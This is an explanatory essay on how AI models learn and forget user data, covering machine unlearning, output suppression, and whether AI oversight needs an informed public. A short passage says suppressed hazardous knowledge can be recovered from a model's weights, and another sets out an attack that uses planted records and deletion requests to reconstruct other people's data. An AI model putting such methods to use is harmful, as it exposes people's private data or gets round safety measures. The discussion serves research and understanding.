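One control let users opt out of having their chats used for training. Just over half of respondents (54%) correctly answered that the company would stop using their chats in future but the model would keep the patterns it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose those patterns too, and 10% thought the setting would change nothing. When asked about deleting their chats or their account, almost all expected the company to erase the data within a few days. Almost half also expected the model to lose what it had learned from the chats, immediately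 or within days.

That last expectation is wrong for the chatbots they were using. Malki and colleagues found no widespread commercial use of methods for removing chosen data from large language models. Deleting a chat can keep it out of later training runs, depending on the company's policy, but it doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

The same survey gives a reason to doubt that this answer is a firm belief. Respondents later read a scenario in which information stays in a model after someone deletes the original. About 98% thought this was possible, and 52% had come across the idea before. So most of the people who expected deletion to remove information from the weights also accepted, a few minutes later, that it might not. Their first answer was probably a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar button. Their use of these controls may matter more. About 31% had deleted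 their chat history, but only 7% had opted out of training, and fewer than a third knew they could opt out.

People who have wanted a chatbot to forget something tend to be less trusting. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected 179 such incidents from 146 Americans and sorted them into 15 categories. Because the study recruited only people with this experience, it can't show how common the experience is, but it does show what people regret. Some categories, such as health and religious or political belief, also appear in privacy laws, while others, such as loneliness, a low opinion of oneself, or a conflict with an acquaintance, don't fit the usual lists. In one of the paper's examples, a user doesn't mind a chatbot remembering that they work in technology, but does mind it remembering that they are secretly looking for another job.

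Many of these people had shared the information because they needed help with it. Afterwards, some deleted it repeatedly or told the chatbot to forget it, but still doubted that it was "truly gone". Others did nothing because they did not know what would work. One complained that the information had been "ingested by the model", which is close to what the people with the training-data theory feared.

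Xu and colleagues built a tool called Fence that keeps chosen categories of information out of a chatbot's memory while leaving them available in the current conversation. Fifteen people who tried it found it more trustworthy and easier to understand than removing information afterwards. However, Fence deals only with memory, and the team did not address the use of chats for training. A user who thinks memory and training data are the same could easily overestimate the protection.

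### Deleting a fact from a conversation

A company can hold a fact such as a daughter's peanut allergy in four places, and deleting it requires something different in each.

| Where the fact is | What deletion requires | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Delete the message and the later replies that drew on it | Backups, and notes saved from the chat |
| External memory | Delete the note and any summary that includes it | The conversation the note came from |
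| Training set | Find every copy and remove it before the next training run | Models that have already trained on it |
| Weights | Train a new model without the data, or try to approximate the result | Whatever the model can infer from other data |

Even the kind of forgetting in the top row is harder than it looks. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example from each of three chatbots. A user told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget it, and the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Another example shows a user deleting a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but then mentioned it again because it was still in the chat. Google's Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its replies to those prompts stay in the conversation and can reveal the deleted information. These examples show that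 a chatbot's promise to forget is not reliable evidence that it will, but they don't show how often each failure happens.

Ohrimenko uses the case of a user who says "I live in Paris" to define what deletion should mean. A message influences a later reply directly if it was in the model's context when the model produced that reply, and indirectly if the context included an earlier reply that the message had influenced. To delete the message faithfully, the software has to remove it and everything it influenced.

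The indirect part matters because information can outlast the message that contained it. Suppose the model receives only the five latest messages. The user names Paris in message 1, and the model uses this in message 4. When the model writes message 8, it receives messages 3 to 7. These include message 4, so message 8 can still reveal the city even though the model no longer receives message 1.

Under this definition, if the software puts the whole conversation into the context every time, deleting one message means deleting every reply after it. Ohrimenko therefore designed a system that selects only the relevant past messages for each reply and records which ones it used. A deletion then removes fewer replies, and in tests the system deleted most of the targeted information while staying useful. However, the definition requires only that the model no longer receives the deleted messages,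 so a company could meet it and still keep the text on its servers.

### Removing data from the weights

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, who specialize in machine learning, law and policy, explain that nobody can pick out one training example in a model's weights and delete it like a record in a database. According to *Memory Undone* (2026), deletion in machine learning often weakens or redistributes the data's influence rather than removing it completely.

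Engineers can, however, delete the example from the training set and train a new model. Researchers call this retraining from scratch, and they use it to define success for machine unlearning, the name for methods that remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, give the usual definition. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the training data and *x* the item to delete. An unlearning method *R* starts from the data, the trained model and the item, and produces a new model. It is exact if

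*R*(*D*, *A*(*D*), *x*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D* without *x*).

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights. The new model must be one the company would have been just as likely to get by training without the item.

Retraining from scratch meets this definition automatically. To check it, an auditor needs the company's records of what went into the new training run, but doesn't need to test the model's answers. However, the company has to repeat the whole training run, which Bogen and colleagues describe as often prohibitively expensive for the largest models. It could collect requests and retrain once for all of them, but then people would have to wait.

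Engineers can reduce the amount of retraining a deletion requires if they plan for it before training. For example, they can split the data into 20 parts and train a separate small model on each, so that a deletion means retraining only one of the 20. This doesn't help with a large model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) reports exact deletion in language models with billions of weights, achieved by replaying a recorded training run without the chosen data. This makes exact deletion a realistic aim for models well beyond the small classifiers of earlier research, if the developer kept the necessary records. The paper acknowledges that a model with the right weights may still not behave as desired.

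Approximate unlearning changes a model's existing weights instead of retraining it. *UNO* (2025) describes a simple version before proposing a faster method. The simple version increases the model's prediction error on the data to be forgotten, the reverse of ordinary training. This makes the model much less likely to produce, say, a private message. But the model uses the same weights for all other text, so the change can also damage answers that nobody wanted to alter.

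Some approximate methods come with a proof that the new model is statistically close to a retrained one. According to Bogen and colleagues, these proofs rest on assumptions that do not always hold in practice, and nearly all of them concern models simpler than chatbots. Researchers also test the methods directly. They may compare the new model with a retrained one, but this requires the retraining that the method is meant to avoid. Or they may try a membership inference attack, which looks for signs that a particular item was in the training data.

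*Unlearning at Scale* cites work from 2025 in which language models still leaked private information after unlearning, and other work in which researchers quickly restored behaviour that a model had apparently forgotten. In October 2026, Cianfarani and Cohen still considered unlearning methods unsuitable for large-scale use. The survey respondents who expected a model to forget their chats within days were expecting something that researchers can do in some conditions but companies do not generally offer.

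### Suppressing what a model produces

Most methods called unlearning in chatbots and image generators aim instead for output suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely but may leave the information in the model. Engineers can fine-tune the model to avoid a subject, add an instruction to the context, or put a filter between the model and the user.

Suppression usually takes far less computing power than retraining, and it can target a general idea instead of a list of documents. Researchers check it by asking the model about the subject. Safety researchers often use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer-security risks, and look for a lower score after the change. A lower score shows only that the model does worse on those questions in that form, and *UNO* warns that attackers may still be able to recover the knowledge from the weights.

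A filter can require the knowledge it is meant to hide. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him. A company could remove every trace of the character from its image model and still need to keep that knowledge in the filter.

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this unlearning. *Unlearning at Scale* reports a 2026 proposal to use the word only for deleting specified training data, and other words for suppression, editing and refusal. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) distinguish three senses of the term that serve different people's needs, and think it is unclear whether the methods match their ethical goals. The public has the same problem with "unlearning" as with "learning". A reader who hears that a company's model has unlearned a name cannot tell from the word whether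 the company retrained the model or added a filter.

### Why deleted information can come back

Bogen and colleagues set out five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. The most basic is that suppression does not replace removal. If a law requires a company to take someone's data out of a model, a filter on the output probably won't satisfy it, because the data still shaped the weights. (What particular laws require is a separate subject.)

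Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. Suppose a company deletes a phone number from the training data and retrains. The new model still learns what phone numbers look like and could produce the deleted one. The paper also gives a real example, the image generator CommonCanvas, which can still draw Mickey Mouse. Its developers trained it without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, but the training data included people's own photographs in which he appears.

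Anyone trying to close this gap must decide how much to delete. Removing the official pictures of Spiderman leaves photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might work, but the model would lose much that nobody objected to. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) also considers data that resembles the deleted items, using it to examine where current methods depart from the original definition of unlearning.

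The gap is most serious for privacy when the model infers something about a person from other people's data. If a woman has her medical records removed and the company retrains the model perfectly, the training data still covers many people of her age who live nearby and have similar histories. Someone could type her age and address into the chatbot, ask about her health, and get a correct guess, even though none of her data is in the weights. The example of the song and the playlist does not prepare people for this, because there the company derived its profile from the user's own choices.

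Another mismatch is that even perfect control over a model's outputs would not stop someone from using a harmless answer to cause harm. Both removal and suppression can also change the model's answers on subjects that nobody meant to affect.

These arguments concern what the methods can achieve in principle, not how often deleted information comes back. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may make similar outputs less likely. How much the mismatches matter also depends on what the person wanted. If someone objects to a company profiting from their diary without permission, retraining the model without it gives them what they asked for, even if the model can still write a similar diary. Retraining may not satisfy someone who wants nobody to learn about an illness.

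### How one deletion can expose someone else

Deleting a person's data can also reveal it. Suppose a system publishes the total income of five people, which is 216,000 euros. Alice, one of the five, asks the system to delete her data, and it publishes a new total of 168,000 euros. Anyone who saw both totals can subtract one from the other and learn that Alice earns 48,000 euros.

The system did nothing wrong by the usual definition. It would also have published 168 if it had added up the four remaining incomes from scratch, so even perfect retraining reveals exactly what Alice wanted to delete.

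*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk can fall on other people, even if Alice accepted it for herself when she made the request. Suppose the system publishes the median income instead, and takes the lower of the two middle values when the number of people is even. With all five people, the median is 42. After Alice leaves, the remaining incomes are 31, 35, 42 and 60, and the system publishes 35, which is the exact income of someone who made no request.

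Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact median reveals one person's income even before any deletion, so perhaps the fault in this example lies in publishing the median at all. They therefore looked for a calculation that is safe until people start deleting their data. A simplified version of one of their attacks runs as follows.

Suppose a system counts the records for each age in its data, divides each count by 3, and publishes how many ages leave a remainder of 2. Adding or removing one person changes this number by at most one, so a little random noise is enough to hide any individual. Assume that no two real people in the data have the same age, and that an attacker has planted six false records with the age 41. The attacker asks the system to delete two of them, which leaves four. If a real person is 41, there are five records in total, the remainder is 2, and the published number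 goes up by one. If nobody is 41, there are only the four false records, the remainder is 1, and the number stays the same. The attacker then deletes one more false record, leaving three, so the test can be repeated.

The noise hides the answer to a single test, but the attacker can repeat the procedure for many different groups of ages and combine the answers to reconstruct most of the data. This version of the attack needs a great many false records. The paper's main theorem uses a more elaborate calculation, for which the number of false records needed can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows. The theorem applies to every definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies, including most of the influential ones.

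Cohen and colleagues designed these calculations, which use invented statistics, to prove a point. They did not extract anyone's data from a chatbot. The attacker must also see the system's output after each round of deletions, so a company that handles requests in large batches reveals less. But the problem also appeared in an experiment by Carlini and others, cited by Cianfarani and Cohen, in which removing the training items most exposed to membership inference attacks left other items more exposed than before.

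The paper proposes a new standard, under which someone who sees the original model and then requests deletions should learn nothing more about the remaining people than the original model and the deleted values already reveal. The median fails this standard, but the sum meets it because the totals before and after the deletion disclose only Alice's own income. A company that followed the standard would protect the people who stay, but Alice would still need to know that deleting her data can reveal her income.

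### When people delete together

Deletion requests can also change how well a model works. Researchers usually test unlearning by deleting items at random, but people who ask for deletion have reasons, and they may talk to each other. Cianfarani and Cohen therefore model requesters who can be adaptive, responding to how the model changes after each deletion, and collective, acting on knowledge of the whole training set. In the paper's example of a collective request, members of a romance authors' guild vote to have all their novels deleted from a language model.

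To find the largest possible effect, Cianfarani and Cohen assume that the requesters want to make the model as inaccurate as they can. In their simplest case, the population has two equally large groups, and the model has to learn one yes-or-no fact about each. It gets the fact right as long as at least one record from that group remains. The requesters may delete up to about half the expected number of training records. Because the training set is a random sample, each group has an even chance of being small enough to delete completely.

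Requesters who coordinate know which group is smaller and can delete it completely three times out of four. The model's predictions for about half the population are then no better than chance, which gives an error rate of 1/4, so the average error is 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%. Requesters who cannot coordinate have to guess which group to delete and succeed only half the time, so the average error is 1/2 × 1/4, or 12.5%. Coordination therefore makes the average error one and a half times as large. Being able to react to changes in the model raised the error much less, by about 6% in the cases examined.

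The effect was smaller in a realistic test. Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, then deleted 9,000 of them (36%) and retrained it on the rest. Accuracy fell to 83.2% when they deleted pictures at random, and to 81.6% when they deleted the pictures that contributed most to accuracy, which requires knowledge of the whole set. Either way the model lost more than four percentage points, so the number of deletions mattered more than their coordination. They suspect that a better estimate of each picture's value would have widened the difference.

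A guild of authors would not know the whole training set and might not want to do any damage. But its members write the same kind of book, and the paper notes that deleting an entire category is likely to harm a model much more than deleting the same number of items at random. Earlier researchers called it a "data strike" when people withhold their data to pressure a technology company. A strike through deletion requests would affect an existing model only if the company removed the data from the model's weights. If the company deleted only the stored copies, the strike would have no effect until the next model was trained.

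## The view that oversight needs an informed public

Some people hold that citizens can't oversee AI unless they know roughly how it works. Their best argument is that people ask for remedies that fit what they believe caused a problem. If that belief is wrong, the remedy may do nothing, and they may never think of one that would work.

Voters may not notice this failure the way they would notice a cold room. A government can pass a useless rule, companies can obey it, and voters can still believe the problem is solved. Anyone can also easily mislead them by offering a remedy that fits the mistaken theory.

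### The bad rule and the wrong entry

Suppose a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men. Someone who thinks programmers wrote the rules, as a third of Americans did in the Searchlight survey, may demand that the company find and delete the one about women's pay.

The chatbot probably contains no such rule. The model picked up the tendency from its training text, and it is spread across the weights. If a law ordered companies to delete discriminatory rules, this company could truthfully report that it had none. A more useful law would require the company to give the chatbot thousands of pairs of requests that differ only in the person's sex, and to publish the average gap in the salaries it suggests. If the gap is large, engineers can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning can have side effects, so Lin recommends checking afterwards for lost abilities and shifts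 in values. Someone who thinks the fix is to delete one line would see no need for these checks.

The mistaken belief that programmers write an AI system's rules also affects whom people blame for biased results. People who believe this may look for a prejudiced programmer and want a law that punishes intent, even though the bias can arise without anyone at the company intending it.

Now suppose the chatbot tells people that a local councillor took bribes, when she actually reported someone else for taking them. People who think that answers come from a database, as 45% did in the same survey, would ask the company to correct the wrong entry. But the accusation may not appear in any document. The model may have produced it because her name often appears near the word "bribery". The company could block her name, but this would also suppress true statements about her and about other people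 with the same name. It could also fine-tune the model, or make the chatbot consult reliable sources before it answers.

Checking the repair is also different. One look can confirm that a database entry is correct, but a chatbot has to be tested many times. If it makes the accusation in one reply out of 20, a single test will miss it 95% of the time, and ten independent tests will all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). It takes 59 independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the accusation at least once. A right to correction designed for databases would not require repeated testing.

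Both demands do suit some cases. A company's standing instructions to a chatbot can contain a bad rule, and if the chatbot took the accusation from a web page, correcting the page is the right remedy. The argument is that people with the wrong theory can't tell when these remedies will work.

### Global warming and the ozone hole

Climate change is the closest precedent. In 1989 Kempton, who had earlier studied how people understand thermostats, interviewed Americans about global warming and found that they fitted it into categories they already had, including ozone depletion. Ozone depletion is a separate problem, in which CFCs, chemicals once common in spray cans, thinned the layer high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. Global warming happens mainly because carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas traps heat.

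*What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Bostrom et al., 1994) used open-ended interviews to study people's mental models. Interviewees generally thought warming was bad and highly likely. They often blamed cars, industry, spray cans and pollution in general, and they expected more skin cancer, which is an effect of ozone loss. In line with these beliefs, most proposed controlling pollution in general, and few mentioned carbon dioxide or energy use. They also seemed unaware that the government had already banned CFCs for nonessential uses, so some worried about spray cans even though regulators had largely dealt with them.

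The researchers then turned the interviews into a questionnaire. In a second paper with the same title, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) gave it to two convenience samples of well-educated people. According to Whitmarsh (2009), only 18% of respondents mentioned burning fossil fuels without a prompt.

*Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010) compared answers given in Pittsburgh in 1992 with those of a similarly educated group who completed the same questionnaire in 2009. The later group rarely named ozone depletion as a cause of warming and was far more likely to name energy use. It had also begun to distinguish actions against climate change from good environmental practice in general, which the 1992 group could not do. But many still did not understand that warming comes mainly from carbon dioxide, or that fossil fuels are the largest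 source of that gas, and many cited natural cycles as a key cause.

Interviews from about the same time were less encouraging. Bostrom, Reynolds and Hudson (2011) report that 51% of 56 people interviewed in the Pacific Northwest in 2008 named fossil fuels as a cause, and nearly a third named carbon dioxide. But 60% named "pollution", by which some meant burning coal and others littering. Ozone depletion came up almost as often as carbon dioxide. A long conversation may bring out ideas that a questionnaire does not, and the two studies recruited different people. For the same reasons, the rise from 18% to 51% is not a reliable measure of what the public learned.

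It is also unclear why the ozone error became less common. Weber and Stern (2011), in *Public Understanding of Climate Change in the United States*, link its decline to the ozone hole's disappearance from the news. They say that people still confused climate change with pollution at least as often as in the early 1990s, despite continuing efforts to explain the science. People may have stopped giving one wrong answer without learning how climate change works.

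In a Yale University survey described in CleanTechnica's *Americans Have Some Strange Ideas About What Causes Global Warming* (2010), many Americans believed in misdirected remedies: 69% thought that banning aerosol spray cans would reduce global warming, and 67% thought the same of reducing toxic waste. Asked for the single most effective action, respondents most often chose switching to renewable energy, but only 36% did so. *Laypeople's Affective Images of Energy Transition Pathways* cites a study in which people who blamed carbon dioxide supported policies such as taxes on fossil fuels, while those who blamed natural events gave the most support to engineering technologies.

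Being wrong about how long carbon dioxide stays in the air may do more harm than being wrong about spray cans. Dryden (2018) found that people think it stays about as long as ordinary air pollution. Weber and Stern point out that this belief makes it seem as if the air will clear soon after emissions fall, when most greenhouse gases go on warming the planet for decades or centuries. People who expect a quick recovery have less reason to support early action.

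### Wrong theories and support for the right policy

People with a wrong theory can still support an effective policy. Fleming, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Indiscriminate, irrelevant, and sometimes wrong*, interviewed 77 Americans and ran surveys of 1,013 and 1,820 more. One interviewee said that air pollution weakens the ozone layer, which lets in more ultraviolet light and warms the earth. In the surveys, people judged whether statements such as "toxic wastes are a major cause of global warming" were true, and said how much they supported cutting carbon emissions.

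People who believed that pollution and ozone loss cause warming were more likely to support cutting emissions. In the larger survey, the researchers estimated that an average level of this belief, compared with none, raised the probability of support by 25 percentage points. Belief that natural variation is a major cause lowered it by 7 points. These estimates control for political ideology, other knowledge about climate change, age and sex.

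Fleming and colleagues stress that the figures don't show what causes what. People who care about the environment may support every environmental policy and, for the same reason, blame every environmental problem. Some of the supposed error also comes from differing definitions, since several interviewees counted carbon dioxide as air pollution, as American regulators do. Still, the researchers warn that teaching people to separate greenhouse gases from other pollution could weaken support for climate policy.

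These results limit the argument from misdirected remedies but don't refute it. Supporting every environmental measure does no harm if the government can adopt them all, but when money or parliamentary time is short, such support doesn't help to choose between cleaning up toxic waste and replacing coal. Similarly, a voter who mistakenly believes that AI companies can delete bad rules from their chatbots loses little if they also want the companies to test the chatbots' advice, but a great deal if they think deletion makes testing unnecessary.

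### Educating the public

Many people conclude from this that citizens need to be taught more. In *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017) argue that people may find it hard to make informed decisions without some grasp of climate science, so experts have an ethical duty to communicate it well. Ranney and Clark found that almost no Americans knew how greenhouse gases warm the planet.

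Efforts to teach the public about AI are already under way. In 2018, the University of Helsinki and a Finnish technology company launched Elements of AI, a free online course that aimed to reach 1% of Finns. But voluntary courses tend to attract people who are already interested, so they may miss those with the least accurate ideas about how AI learns.

The European Union's AI Act went further and made AI literacy a legal duty. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems to do what they can to ensure their staff have sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. Both versions concern people who work with AI. A bank may have to teach its loan officers about a credit-scoring system, but not the customers it scores or the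 citizens who vote on how to regulate it. The provision may make AI safer to use at work, but it does little to create the informed public that, on this view, oversight needs.

The usual objection to teaching the public comes from the history of science communication. Researchers use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that the public distrusts science because it lacks knowledge, so supplying the facts will win its support. In a 1985 report, Britain's Royal Society encouraged scientists to do much more to explain their work. By 2000, after the BSE crisis had shown that the government's assurances about the safety of beef were wrong, a House of Lords committee was more concerned about trust and called for dialogue with the public.

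The American climate debate gives further reason to doubt this view. Weber and Stern argue that the problem often comes from distrust of the people who provide climate models and data, and not mainly from a lack of knowledge. They note that Americans know roughly as much about climate change as people elsewhere. Political polarisation is most evident among Americans who consider themselves well informed. Wording can also sway people, however much they know about the mechanism. In one study, 65% of Republicans were willing to pay an emissions fee on airline tickets when researchers called it a carbon offset, but only 27% when they called it a carbon tax.

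People who know less about an issue do seem easier to sway. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reports that a national debate on global warming in the autumn of 1997 had the most effect on people who knew least about the subject. This does not mean the debate misled them, since the least informed also have the most to learn. The debate also divided Democrats and Republicans.

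The deficit model predicts that people who learn the facts will come to agree with scientists. The argument from misdirected remedies implies only that they will ask for things more likely to achieve what they want, which might include opposing a technology more effectively. Evidence that learning the facts doesn't lead people to agree with scientists therefore counts heavily against the deficit model but does little to weaken the argument about remedies.

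What people learn may also matter more than how much. *Fighting Climate Change* surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them educational videos. Videos that explained how climate policies work increased support for them, while videos that only described the effects of climate change did not. For AI, this suggests explaining what a testing requirement or a right to correction would do, and not only how a model learns. (How well such explanations work for AI is a separate subject.)

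Teachers can't assume that everyone starts from the same mistake. Weber and Stern advise starting from the mental models people already have, because teaching that ignores them usually fails. *Mental models of climate policy among the public* shows how hard this could be. It surveyed 1,200 people in Ireland about how climate change, climate policy, economic growth and health affect one another. People were confident in their answers, but these varied so much that the researchers found neither a dominant model nor a clear set of rival ones.

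### Leaving more to experts

Others start from the same premise and conclude that the public should decide less. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to jurors. It would be unjust to convict a defendant if the jury had ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks it is also unjust to subject people to the decisions of ignorant or irrational voters. He therefore defends epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge. One version would give the vote only to people who pass a test, or give them extra votes.

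In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan adds that voters' mistakes do not cancel out. If uninformed people guessed at random, they would divide evenly between two policies and the informed minority would decide the result. But when most mistakes lean the same way, the uninformed can outvote the informed. Confusing climate change with pollution is a mistake of this kind, and perhaps so is believing that chatbots look up their answers. The Irish answers about climate policy were more scattered, so Caplan's argument may be weaker there.

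Brennan also discusses a version of epistocracy that lets everyone vote. Citizens state their preferences, give demographic information and take a test of basic knowledge. Statisticians then estimate what the public would have wanted if everyone had scored full marks. The choice of test questions could decide whether this simulated public wanted more climate policy or less. In the larger climate survey by Fleming and colleagues, each step closer to the correct answers about pollution and ozone went with an 8% lower probability of supporting emissions cuts, while each step closer on the other climate questions went with a probability about 8% higher. The method also assumes that the correlation between knowledge and preferences shows how people would change their minds if they learned more. Fleming and colleagues say their data cannot establish this.

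Johannes Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) reaches a more moderate conclusion. Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, arguing that such participation overlaps with existing institutions, that its burdens create new injustices, and that it can overlook important moral problems. He proposes making the agencies that already carry out policy more democratic, so he does not want to put experts beyond democratic control. His argument does not depend on voters being ignorant, and someone can accept it while rejecting Brennan's voting tests.

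Giving experts more power helps only if they know better than the public, and people in authority make the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports that British legislators share the public's mistake about how soon emissions must peak to limit warming to 1.5°C. The correct answer was 2025, which only 10% of Germans chose.

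Academic publishers, who employ highly educated specialists, have made similar mistakes about AI. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science warn that language models may reproduce substantial passages from existing sources. Lin thinks this warning encourages people to picture a model as a look-up table, and gives too little attention to the more common failure of paraphrasing someone's argument without credit. Journals' AI policies have not achieved much either. In an analysis Lin cites, about 70% of journals had such policies, mostly requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. Authors rarely disclosed it, and AI-assisted writing was as common in journals with a policy as in those without one.

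Specialists can also do much better than this. Lin praises guidance in which NIST, the American standards agency, treats pretrained, adapted and deployed systems separately. NIST asks organisations to document fine-tuning and retrieval and to monitor systems after release. Few voters would think to ask for this, which is a good reason to let specialists write the details of a rule, but a weaker reason to let them choose its aims.

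A citizen who defers to experts on the causes of climate change at least gets a clear answer. Weber and Stern cite a study in which 97–98% of the most active and prominent climate scientists who had signed public statements on climate change agreed that humans are causing it. Experts on AI disagree about more basic matters. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's Turing Award with them, dismissed such fears. He was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and many others who understand large models well work for the companies that sell them.

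Those interests don't necessarily make the experts wrong, but they make it harder for outsiders to know whom to believe. Weber and Stern, for example, describe a campaign against climate science that was funded partly by major oil and gas companies and relied on a small number of dissenting scientists. Several of the most prominent had earlier helped the tobacco industry play down the dangers of smoking. Even if the public had left the question to "experts", it would still have needed some way to choose between them.

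### What would count against the view

If the argument from misdirected remedies is right, people who want the same outcome will choose different rules when they hold different theories of how AI learns. Researchers could test this by asking people who equally want accurate chatbots to choose between a right to correct entries and compulsory repeated testing. If people who think of AI as a database were no more likely than others to choose the right to correct entries, the first step of the argument would be wrong. The argument would also be weakened if those who chose that right switched as soon as a trusted organisation told them it would not work, because they would then need good advice more than an understanding of training.

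A harder test of this view is whether the public's mistakes affect the law. Large majorities of Americans thought that banning spray cans would reduce global warming, yet governments' main climate policies have dealt with energy and carbon. Officials and legislators evidently corrected for some of the public's mistakes. The belief that the air clears quickly may have been harder to correct for, since voters who hold it can favour the right policy and still see no hurry to adopt it.

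## The view that folk theories are useful knowledge

Many researchers in human-computer interaction and in critical algorithm studies, which examines the social effects of algorithms, think a folk theory should be judged by what it lets people do, not by how closely it matches an engineer's account. People who treated the thermostat as a valve still kept their houses warm, and someone who can't explain how a recommendation system works may know how to get a post seen. These researchers also argue that the people a system affects often notice harm that its makers have missed. If so, a public that is wrong about how AI systems are trained could still be good at reporting failures, which is one part of oversight.

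### Knowing how to live with an algorithm

The best-known concept in this tradition is the "algorithmic imaginary", from Bucher's (2016) paper of that name. The term covers how people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they work, as well as what this thinking leads people to do. Bucher insists that it does not mean a false belief. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, Bucher searched Twitter for personal remarks about Facebook's algorithm, contacted 47 of the people who had made them, and questioned by email the 25 who agreed.

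One Facebook user, a musician called Michael, had "no clue what the actual algorithm is" but still had rules for dealing with it. He posted on certain nights, used excited words, and believed that few people would see a post unless it drew likes and comments within about ten minutes. Another user went out of his way to like and comment on friends' posts so that more people would see them. Facebook's system learned from what users did, so Bucher argues that such habits helped to shape the algorithm itself.

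Bucher shows that folk theories change people's behaviour, but not that the theories work. When Michael released an album, he followed all his rules and got 35 plays and no downloads. He suspected that Facebook promoted only the posts people had paid for. He couldn't tell whether that was the reason, whether his rules were wrong, or whether few people wanted the album.

Cotter (2022), in *Practical knowledge of algorithms*, distinguishes knowing that an algorithm does something from knowing how to get things done where an algorithm decides what people see. Cotter studied BreadTube, a loose network of left-wing YouTube creators and their audiences, through its online discussions and 20 interviews. Many members believed that YouTube's algorithm rewarded rivalry and quarrels, so established creators deliberately promoted smaller ones. One promoted smaller creators in every video, with a new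 spooky introduction each time so that viewers wouldn't skip the promotion. Another reported that interviews with lesser-known creators were often the videos that lost the channel the most subscribers.

Cotter explains this odd form of self-promotion as a way for members to act on their belief in solidarity. It also had a practical purpose. Members knew that YouTube recommends videos that the same people tend to watch, and they hoped that links between large and small channels would lead viewers from one to the other. Cotter did not measure whether the links had this effect.

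A folk theory can therefore include a view of how a system ought to treat people. In *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) looked for such views in 368,359 tweets about ChatGPT from February to June 2023. Two of the five topics they found were critical, one about fairness and transparency and the other about worries over what ChatGPT could generate. The researchers also saw the influence of people who work on AI ethics, so the tweets are not purely lay opinion.

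### When the company denies it

In 2020 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said that "Shadowbanning is not a thing," but many users were sure that it was. According to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, people use the word for many ways a platform may remove posts or make them less visible without telling the user. Instagram had announced in 2019 that it would recommend fewer posts it considered inappropriate, even if they broke no rule. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) notes that YouTube and Facebook have been the most open about such practices, which they call "borderline content" policies. Mosseri's denial could be true of a secret ban on a whole account and still mislead someone whose posts had stopped reaching strangers.

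In *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter calls this kind of denial "black box gaslighting". People assume a company knows its own algorithm best, and it can use that assumption to discredit critics and make users doubt what they have observed. Cotter based the argument on online discussions and interviews with 17 Instagram influencers. *Platform gaslighting* (2025) reports similar experiences among users who faced undisclosed restrictions, or removals that followed malicious complaints.

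These disputes show that researchers who judge users' beliefs against the company's account will count users who contradict it as mistaken even when they are right. But the existence of shadowbanning doesn't show that any particular user was shadowbanned. Users often can't tell whether a platform has hidden their posts or the posts are unpopular. *Making sense of glitches* argues that accounts vanish from Instagram's search results too regularly for the company's explanation of "technical glitches" to hold. However, two of the three works it cites for this are studies of online advertising, so they provide little evidence about Instagram's search.

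### From a cropped photograph to a confirmed bias

In an algorithm audit, someone sends a system many inputs and draws conclusions from the outputs. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, describe how users do this during ordinary use, often without technical training. The researchers collected 15 cases and studied four in depth. Typically, someone notices a problem and tells others, and people then propose and test explanations. Sometimes the company changes the system.

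The clearest case began in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a light-skinned researcher, posted on Twitter that the video service Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. His picture showed both men side by side. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to make a preview, and the preview showed only Madland. He swapped the two sides of the picture and posted it again, but the preview still showed only him.

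Thousands of people joined in. One user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested the algorithm favoured McConnell's red tie, so the user swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background and the contrast, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer told them the system did not use facial recognition.

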